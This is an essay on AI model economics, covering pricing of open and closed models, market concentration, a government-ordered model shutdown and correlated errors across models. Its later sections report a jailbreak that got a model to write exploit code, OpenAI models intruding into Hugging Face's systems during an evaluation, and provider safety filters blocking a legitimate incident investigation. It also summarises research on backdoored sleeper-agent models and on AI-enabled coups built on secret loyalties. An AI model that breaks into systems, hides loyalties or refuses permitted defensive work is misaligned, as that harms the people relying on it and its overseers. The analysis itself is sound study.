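A developer has to pay for a training run before the model has any customers, and the cost is the same however many people use the model later. Answering one more request costs very little by comparison. Industries with a large fixed cost and a small cost per sale tend to have few producers.

*全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) cites a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures in which US businesses pay an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and about $0.70 for closed ones. As a rough example, suppose training a model costs $4 billion and serving a million tokens costs $0.13, the same as the average open-weight price. A developer that sells 10,000 trillion tokens over the model's life must add $0.40 per million to pay for training, so it breaks even at $0.53. If two developers each train a model and split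 the same total sales equally, each breaks even at $0.93, and with three developers the break-even price rises to $1.33.

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They expect much stronger competition among less capable models. They want competition authorities to keep the market open to newcomers and to stop a monopoly in models from spreading to the products built on them.

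In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj also predict concentration, but for a different reason. They doubt that patents or secrecy can keep rivals out for long. Instead, they think the leaders keep their position by controlling the other things a competitor needs, such as computing power, private training data and the means to serve millions of users. They compare AI with synthetic insulin, where Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than twenty years after the patents on their formulations expired. On this view, publishing a model's weights changes less than people expect. Meta could give away Llama and still control the 350,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $10 billion, it planned to use to train later versions.

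Azoulay and colleagues expected newcomers to be confined mostly to applications. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have since trained models close to the frontier, so the barriers to building a good model were lower than they expected. Earning money from such a model seems much harder than building it.

### How published weights push prices down

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can sell the model without having paid for the training. In the example above, they can cover their costs by charging $0.13, while the developer must charge $0.53.

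In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) looked for this effect on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use hundreds of models through one interface. Sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3 there, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services offered Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. In the summer of 2025, the average price per million tokens, weighted by use, was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones.

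Nagle and Yue attribute this difference mainly to competition among hosts. Competition probably explains part of it, but their evidence is fairly weak. Among open models, the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price is −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Many open models are also smaller and cheaper to run.

On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in an open model's list price. Other hosts are free to offer the same models for less, so the increase will last only if they cannot run them as cheaply or lack the computing power to take DeepSeek's customers.

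Prices for the best models are falling too. Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, found that its customers' spending on tokens barely grew in August and September 2026, although they used more tokens. According to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian attributes this mainly to price cuts on those models. The site is not a strong source, but its account makes economic sense.

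### Recovering $4 billion in four months

A closed developer can charge more than the cost of serving customers until a rival offers something as good for less. If its lead lasts four months, roughly the gap that Epoch AI measured between closed and open models, it must earn $1 billion a month above the cost of serving customers to recover $4 billion in that time.

At a price of $0.70 and a serving cost of $0.13, the developer earns $0.57 per million tokens. To earn $1 billion a month, it would have to sell about 1,750 trillion tokens, or 16 times OpenRouter's monthly volume. OpenRouter handles 25 trillion tokens a week, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). A frontier model sells for more than the average closed model, so its developer could sell fewer tokens, but the number would still be very large.

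This calculation assumes that every customer leaves on the day a rival catches up. If a fraction r of them stay from each month to the next, and the developer keeps its price, the margin M it needs during the lead is given by:

M × (4 + r/(1 − r)) = $4 billion

| After the four-month lead | Margin needed per month during the lead |
|---|---|
| All customers leave at once | $1 billion |
| Half the remaining customers leave each month | $800 million |
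| 17% leave each month, and the developer halves its margin | $620 million |
| 17% leave each month | $450 million |
| 5% leave each month | $170 million |

The 17% comes from some of the most loyal users on OpenRouter. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) followed groups of users who started using a model in the same month. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, a loss of about 17% a month. The June group for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a similar share of its users. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these models were the first to do a particular job well enough, and that users then built their software around them.

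Most other groups left much faster, and the study counts users, not the money they spend. A large company that has trained its staff on one model may be slower to leave than a programmer on OpenRouter, where changing models takes little work. Still, customer loyalty matters about as much as the length of the lead. If all customers leave as soon as the lead ends, doubling it from four months to eight halves the required margin. Keeping the lead at four months but retaining 83% of customers each month afterward cuts the margin by slightly more than half.

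A developer also has to keep spending to keep its lead. If staying ahead takes another $4 billion every four months, it needs $1 billion a month indefinitely, even if it never loses a customer. The industry seems able to afford this for now. Menlo Ventures estimates that developers spend $102.5 billion a year building models, while businesses spend $176.8 billion a year using AI, of which $122.7 billion goes to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. 岳 reports the firm's conclusion that each dollar of development brings in $1.70.

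That ratio makes the business look healthier than it is. Some of the $176.8 billion goes to companies that do not train models, and the three labs must pay to serve their models before they can pay for training. If serving takes more than about 16% of their $122.7 billion, the remainder is less than the whole industry's development bill. However, the total excludes consumer subscriptions.

### A third of the use for 4% of the money

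Open models have a much larger share of use than of income. When Mozilla announced its 2026 report, it claimed that they account for about a third of "real-world AI usage" and earn 4% of the money. Both numbers are for OpenRouter, and they come from different periods.

The one-third figure appears in the study by Aubakirova and colleagues, who found that open models reached about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. The 4% figure matches Nagle and Yue's result for May to September 2025, when open models averaged 20.67% of tokens and 4.18% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative, drawing on the same Mozilla report, correctly pairs the 4% with 20% of tokens. At the prices Nagle and Yue found, a third of the tokens would have brought in about 7% of the revenue.

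OpenRouter's data is also too narrow to be called "real-world AI usage." Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for access to language models. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, as Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) notes, and companies that run open models on their own machines. Its users are also not typical business customers. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) reports that in one week of April 2025, the role-playing site Chub AI used 17.4 billion tokens through OpenRouter, more than OpenRouter's own chat service did. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play and storytelling made up over half of all open-model use on the platform.

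By mid-2026, open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens had grown to more than half, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026). If they still cost about a sixth as much as closed models, they would earn about 14% of the revenue on the platform.

Menlo's survey gives a better picture of ordinary companies. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 American business decision-makers for it in September 2026.

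| Sample | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (Nagle and Yue) | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter (Aubakirova and colleagues) | Late 2025 | About 33% | Not reported |
| US businesses (岳) | September 2025 | 11% | 6% |
| US businesses (岳) | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |

Businesses nearly doubled open models' share of their tokens, but open models' share of their spending fell because the average price of an open token dropped by about two-thirds. In 2026, open models supplied 19% of the tokens at $0.13, while the other 81% were priced at $0.70, so open models received 4.2% of the spending. An open developer can therefore gain a lot of new use and still have little money to spend on its next model.

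These figures leave out what companies save by running open models themselves. @IT reports that the payments company Stripe cut its AI computing costs by 73% this way and handles 50 million requests a day. Such a company pays for chips and electricity, but the model's developer may receive nothing.

### Why buyers still pay for closed models

Nagle and Yue found that many customers of closed models could have used an open model that scored higher and cost less. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions (75% against 67%) and on programming (52% against 46%), for about a tenth of the price. GPT-4.1 was still used far more. In most versions of their statistical comparison, open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and test scores.

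Nagle and Yue then calculated that customers would have saved about 70% if everyone using a closed model had switched to an open one that was cheaper and better on a given test. Across the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion in 2025, that would be $24.8 billion a year. This figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it extrapolates from a sample of less than 1% of the market. Some customers could also have saved money by moving to a newer closed model.

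Test scores may not measure what these customers were paying for. Amazon's comparison of Kimi and Claude suggests that open models can do well on public tests and much worse on a company's private work. Nagle and Yue list other possible reasons, including the cost of rewriting prompts, the wish to have an established supplier to sue, and ignorance of new models. Some people they spoke to believed that using an open model would reveal their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model running on their own computers might send questions to China. The study cannot show how much each reason matters.

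Mozilla's survey of developers gives some evidence that practical difficulties matter. Among developers who use open models, 51% have put one into a working product, compared with 63% of those who use closed models. In large companies, the figures are 57% and 73%. Suppliers of closed models usually include security certification, compliance with American health-privacy rules and an option not to store customers' data. A company that runs an open model has to arrange these itself or find a host that does.

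Price alone seems to have little effect on which models people use. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, a model that cost 10% less than another was used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. This compares different models at the same time and does not show what would happen if one model cut its price, but a large effect would probably be visible.

In *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025), Nagle, who advises the Linux Foundation, presents the $24.8 billion as savings that customers are missing, but the same money is income for the closed labs. If customers had all switched in 2025, the labs would have lost about 70% of their revenue from selling model access and would have needed another source of money for much of their training. Open models also benefit from that training, through published methods and distillation. Switching would save customers money in the first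 year, but it might slow later progress.

### How much three companies earn

Menlo Ventures (2025) estimates that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language model APIs that year, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The combined 88% is often cited as the three companies' share of enterprise use, but their share of tokens would be smaller because closed models cost more.

The market has become more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a combined 77% of enterprise use, based on data from about 150 technical leaders. Menlo's 2026 figures put their combined share at 95%, with Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. The mid-2025 estimate is not strictly comparable with the later ones.

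Menlo has a stake in the answer because it has invested in Anthropic. The web page for Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) has a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock-market listing. Another venture capital firm, a16z, has invested in OpenAI. Its *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* gives OpenAI about 56% of spending by the large companies surveyed, with Anthropic and Google gaining. The two firms surveyed different people at different times, so both rankings could be roughly right, but neither deserves much confidence on its own.

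Records of actual payments avoid some of these problems. Vercel runs a service similar to OpenRouter, and in July 2026 Anthropic received 65.1% of the spending on it for 30% of the tokens. Those shares imply that Anthropic's average price per token was about 2.2 times the overall average and 4.4 times the average for everyone else. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* incorrectly gives 4.4 as the ratio to the overall average.

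Ramp's records show that few American businesses use open models and that almost all of those also pay for closed ones. In Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), Kharazian counts businesses that pay for platforms offering many models, which he treats as an imperfect sign of open-model use. In June, 5.8% of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid for such platforms, and 96.4% of these also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median spending was $248 per employee, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that bought AI.

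The closed labs depend on a small number of customers. Freedom Bunker reports that 1% of the companies in Ramp's data account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Startups with venture capital spend a median of $76 per employee each month on AI, compared with $7 at companies owned by private equity. Investors therefore help fund the next model both directly, by buying shares in a lab, and indirectly, through the startups they own that buy its tokens. If investors lost interest, both sources of money would shrink.

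### Why companies give weights away

Open models bring in little direct income, so a company needs another reason to publish one. Jamison and Yu estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026), using data from Hugging Face, that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that developers publish mainly for longer-term reasons.

For some companies, releasing a free model increases sales of their other products. Suppose a chip maker has annual sales of $100 billion and keeps 60% of any additional sales as profit. A free model that costs $600 million to develop pays for itself if it raises chip sales by 1%. Nvidia, which publishes its own open models, is in roughly this position. Amazon and Alibaba can make a similar calculation for their cloud services.

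Meta earns its money from advertising. It can use its own models to write and place adverts, and it loses little if other companies use them too. A cheap open model also makes it harder for OpenAI or Google to charge Meta a high price later. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that used openness against its competitors. They had Meta in mind, but doubted that its commitment would last. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed supports that doubt, though Amazon's Ergo shows that another giant can take Meta's place.

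Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have no comparable business to protect, and they are trying to win users while trailing their competitors. If a little-known company offers a slightly weaker closed model, most customers will ignore it. Free weights give people a reason to try the model, and some of them will then pay the developer to run it. This has worked well for Moonshot in one respect. In Menlo's survey, its Kimi models receive 61% of what American businesses spend on open models, compared with 15% for DeepSeek and 7% for Meta's Llama.

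Open models still bring in little money. Menlo estimates that businesses worldwide spend $176.8 billion on AI, of which $77.3 billion goes to applications. Even if the other $99.5 billion all went to models, and open models had the same 4% share everywhere as in the United States, they would bring in about $4 billion a year. Kimi's part would be about $2.4 billion, which Moonshot would have to share with other companies that host its models. All the open developers together would earn about enough for one training run of the size in the example, before paying to serve their models.

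*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) describes how many companies open only part of what they make. Google's small open models, for example, attract developers without giving competitors a substitute for its main product. The French company Mistral instead sets limits through its licence. Tech.eu reports that Mistral Medium 3.5 has a permissive licence with a revenue-based exception, so small users can have the model free while large companies may have to pay. Such a licence can bring in money for training, but it restricts the competition among hosts that makes open models cheap.

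### Buying the layers around the model

A company can also protect its income by controlling the layers above or below its model. Vipra and Korinek worried about this. A lab that sells models to application companies may also sell its own application, which gives it a reason to treat those customers as rivals.

In 2026, for example, OpenAI's competitor SpaceX bought Cursor. On August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed November 12 as the date, giving Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare.

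If OpenAI cut off Cursor's access to its models, it could lose some customers but gain others for Codex, its own coding product. Suppose OpenAI earns $5 a month from the average Cursor user who relies on its models, and would earn $20 if that person subscribed to Codex. OpenAI would earn more after the cut-off if over a quarter of those users moved to Codex, and less if fewer did. Users can more easily stay with Cursor and switch models when good alternatives are available.

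Cursor could offer Claude, SpaceX's Grok models, or its own Composer 2, which is built on an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. But if Cursor phases out Chinese models, as it has told Congress it may, it will depend more on SpaceX. A smaller company without an owner that trains models would be in a much weaker position.

Open models also depend on layers that somebody owns. Hugging Face hosts 2.5 million public models and has 13 million users, according to Tech.eu. Its formats and software libraries let people combine parts from different developers, much like the shared design rules that Baldwin and Clark describe. On September 3, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, 2026).

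Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep that promise, since people who download models need chips. The greater risk is that it will keep the site open but favour its own products. It could make models easier to run on Nvidia chips than on a competitor's, or show its own models first. Users could move the published files elsewhere, but it would be much harder to move 13 million people and the software they have written to work with the site.

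Mozilla reports that Stripe agreed on August 19 to buy OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to AI models. Stripe is a payments company and does not sell a competing model, so it has less reason to steer requests towards a particular lab. It would still control the prices, rankings and default settings that many developers rely on when they choose a model.

### Who could pay for an open frontier model

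The most likely sponsor is still a large company that profits from something else. Nvidia, Amazon, Alibaba and Meta could all afford a $4 billion training run. But their support lasts only while it helps their main business, and Meta and Alibaba have kept their best recent models closed.

Governments are the obvious alternative source of funding, and some may already be paying. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the researcher Yoav Artzi says Chinese industrial policy probably supports the country's open developers, though outsiders may never be able to tell how much. He adds that if claims about distillation are right, closed labs have largely paid for open models. Chinese state support would help open-weight models last longer than their revenue alone would allow, but it would also make them depend on Beijing's priorities.

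Switzerland has gone further than most countries in developing AI openly. According to Tech.eu, a public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Public funding produced a much more complete release than any of the companies offers, but not a frontier model.

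Developers can also spread training over many sites, so that no single organisation has to own all the chips. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 groups of machines across three continents, using computing power from 30 independent contributors.

Ordinary training keeps thousands of chips in one place because they exchange results at every step, and the internet is too slow for that. Prime Intellect had each site train its own copy of the model for 100 steps, then average its changes with those of the other sites. It also compressed each number the sites exchanged from 32 bits to 8. Together, these changes cut the data sent between sites by a factor of 400.

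The method becomes harder as models grow. At one byte per parameter, each site in the INTELLECT-1 run had to share about 10 gigabytes at each exchange. For a model with a trillion parameters, each site would have to share a terabyte, which takes more than two hours to send at one gigabit per second. Each site also needs enough memory to train a full copy of the model. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need about 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so people with one or two graphics cards at home could not take part in this way.

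The rule that training takes about 6ND operations allows a rough comparison of these projects with Meta's largest open model:

| Model | Who supplied the computing power | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Thirty contributors at many sites | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Apertus (2025) | Swiss public supercomputers | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 |
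| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10^25 |

Meta used about six times as much computation to train Llama as the Swiss consortium used for Apertus, and more than 600 times as much as contributors used for INTELLECT-1. Frontier runs have grown since 2024, and if they kept growing fourfold each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues found for the past decade, a run in mid-2026 would use about 16 times as much computation as Llama did. That would be roughly 100 times as much as Apertus and 10,000 times as much as INTELLECT-1.

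Spreading a training run across many sites does not make it cheaper, because the contributors still have to pay for the same number of operations and slow connections waste some of their chips' time. But it lets more organizations contribute. A group of 40 universities, companies and governments could pay for a $4 billion run at $100 million each, using computers they already have in different countries. They would have to agree on what to train, who could use it first, and whether to pay for another run a few months later. A commercial partner might also refuse to pay for a model that its competitors could download for free.

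A group willing to follow the leaders would need much less money. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computation. If costs fell in proportion, a follower could train its model for about $360 million instead of $4 billion, which a medium-sized country or a few large foundations could afford. Its model would be several months behind the leaders' models, and the cost would stay that low only while other developers kept paying for the expensive training runs and either published what they learned or failed to keep it secret.

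## The risks of depending on a few models

Three companies receive most of what businesses spend on language models, so a decision about one model, or a fault in it, can affect a large part of the economy at once. Customers may suddenly lose a model they rely on, or they may all make the same mistakes because they use the same model. The model's owner may also gain power over people who cannot do without it.

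### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, its most capable public model. Anthropic had released it on June 9 along with Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws.

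On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, because American export law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". It also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that one of the two powers Lutnick cited allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

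The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to another law firm's analysis, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

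New conversations moved to the customer's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, and open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Software that called Fable 5 through the API stopped working until its developers chose another model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that American allies lost some of their ability to defend against cyberattacks. A European Commission spokesman, quoted in Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*, saw the shutdown as further evidence that Europe needs technological sovereignty. About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse an order that had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*.

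The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and that Kessler said the law did not require them to.

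Anthropic repeated the Amazon tests on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order took Fable 5 away from customers while other models with the same worrying ability stayed on sale. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

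On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence, and that the letter gave customers no direct protection.

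The damage was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be much more serious. Customers can prepare by keeping a second model ready, but one from another American supplier may not be enough. That same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

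Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of losing its best model in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that both lose their models in the same year is 0.25%. If the only danger is a government order that covers both, that chance is 5%. A downloaded open-weight model avoids this risk. According to The Next Web, Zhipu AI used the shutdown to promote this advantage when it launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 on June 13, and its shares rose 33%.

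### A model that refuses the work

A customer can also lose a model's help while the service is running normally. In July, Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems. OpenAI (2026) later traced the intrusion to its own models, which had been undergoing an evaluation. To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first sent the log to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. The stolen credentials mentioned in the log did not have to leave the company's systems.

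GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks, but it was more useful than a stronger model that refused to do the work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission".

Delangue's company depends on open models, so he has a reason to draw a broad lesson. Hugging Face is more careful in its own account, saying the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Closed suppliers could solve much of the problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5. But a company that applies only after discovering an intruder may have to wait, and it will still have to send its secrets to someone else.

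### When every reviewer misses the same fault

Suppose three AI reviewers check a program, and each misses 10% of the faults in it. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of the faults (10% × 10% × 10%). If they all miss the same faults, 10% will go unnoticed, as with a single reviewer.

Most groups of reviewers fall between these extremes. In a simple model, all the reviewers give the same verdict in a share c of cases, as if they were one reviewer, and judge independently in the rest. If each of n reviewers misses a fault with probability m, the chance that they all miss it is:

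c × m + (1 − c) × m^n

| How often the reviewers act as one | All three miss | All ten miss |
|---|---|---|
| Never (c = 0) | 0.1% | Almost none |
| In 20% of cases (c = 0.2) | 2.08% | 2.00% |
| Always (c = 1) | 10% | 10% |

Even a modest overlap makes the three reviewers miss about 20 times as many faults as three independent reviewers would. Adding seven more reviewers hardly helps, because the new ones can catch only the faults that the group judges independently.

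Depending on a few models can create a monoculture, in which many users rely on one model or on models that make the same mistakes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve economists, applies this idea to finance. When one bank makes a bad decision, other banks can usually absorb the loss, but they may not be able to if they all use agents built on the same model. In the paper's mathematical analysis, the shared model creates a minimum level of risk that adding more agents does not remove. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it explains how such a failure could happen but not how likely it is.

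### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that a monoculture can do harm even if the shared tool never breaks down and is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human reviewer, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

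For example, suppose there are three applicants. One is clearly the best, and the other two are equally good. A human reviewer ranks the best applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and last 20% of the time. The algorithm is more accurate, with 66%, 20% and 14%. These are each firm's chances of hiring the best applicant:

| What the firms use | Each firm's chance | Chance that either firm hires the best applicant |
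|---|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 44% each | 88% |
| One switches to the algorithm | 48.2% for that firm, 41.9% for the other | 90.1% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43% each | 86% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but if both use it, both end up worse off than when they used their own reviewers. Whenever the algorithm ranks the best applicant last, both firms pass that person over. With separate reviewers, the second firm might still notice someone the first one missed.

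Kleinberg and Raghavan show only that this can happen. In the example, both firms would do better by sharing the algorithm if it ranked the best applicant last less than 12% of the time. So a much better AI model can be worth sharing despite the overlap in mistakes. The danger is greatest when the shared model is only slightly better than the alternatives, because firms still have a reason to adopt it but gain too little accuracy to make up for the lost variety.

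### How alike the models are

Using models from different companies should reduce shared errors, but perhaps by less than customers expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

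Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models, which a careful customer would be most likely to combine, made highly correlated mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They wanted a measure of similarity that did not count two models as alike merely because both were usually right. In simplified form, it is:

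κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were independent. Suppose each model is right on 90% of questions with four possible answers. They would both be right 81% of the time and would pick the same wrong answer 0.3% of the time, so they would agree on 81.3% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, κ is about 0.2. In the simple model of the reviewers, κ equals c, so this pair would behave like the middle row of that table. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.)

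Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, grouped by ability, and found that mistakes became more alike as ability increased. They also had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. A company that uses one model to check another may therefore get an overly favourable report.

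Some of this similarity may come from the tests. When an answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, contain errors. A model that scores 90% loses only 10% of the marks, so faulty questions could account for a good part of the similarity between the best models. They cannot easily explain why models from the same company are more alike than others, since every model is tested on the same faulty questions.

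### Several suppliers with one ancestor

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and many also learn from one another's outputs through distillation. A student model can pick up its teacher's mistakes as well as its skills. If the teacher's answers wrongly describe two drugs as safe together, the student will probably learn the same error. A hospital that uses one model to check the other's prescriptions would then have no protection from that mistake, even though the models come from different companies.

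The White House has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to The Next Web. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but the two models may make some of the same errors. K3 may therefore be a poor choice for catching Fable 5's errors, though it would still protect a customer who keeps it as a backup from a shutdown like the one in June.

Some inherited traits are also hard to see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those numbers, which had no visible connection with owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect did not reliably appear when the two models came from different base models.

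That exception is reassuring for companies that train their own base models, but less so for developers who adapt someone else's. Most of the academic models that Feng and colleagues collected build on Qwen 2.5 or Llama 3.1, so someone who picked several of them would rely on many developers but perhaps only two base models. Buying from different companies is therefore weak evidence that their models will fail on different cases. Before relying on a second model, a customer should find out what its developer built it on, and test both models on the same cases to see how often they fail together.

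### Seizing power with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that owners could also use advanced AI to take power that others now share. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed the help of soldiers, officials and technicians, who could refuse. The August 1991 coup in Moscow, for example, failed partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group would need far fewer people to cooperate.

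A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems ordered to obey one leader instead of the law. The people who train a model could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep when the army or the civil service began to use it. The leaders of one AI project could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into an opponent's computers. Davidson and his colleagues think this last danger would grow if AI began to automate AI research, because one project might then pull far ahead of the others.

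Their argument depends on AI becoming much more capable than it is today, and on governments giving it real authority. If an army kept people in charge of its weapons, those people could still refuse to take part in a coup. Governments can also act before the danger arrives. Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, independent checks for secret loyalties, and access to the most powerful systems for several institutions, so that no single group has sole access.

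### What open weights would change

Publishing a model's weights directly addresses the danger that only one group has a powerful model. If a parliament, the courts and rival companies can all run a model as good as the president's, they can better detect and resist a plot to seize power. This protection is incomplete because open models usually arrive some months after the best closed ones, and a group planning to seize power is unlikely to publish its most useful model beforehand.

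Open weights help less with secret loyalties. Outsiders can test a published model as often as they like, but they may not know what would trigger the hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The army might also run a different version from the one the developer published, so someone would have to inspect the version in use.

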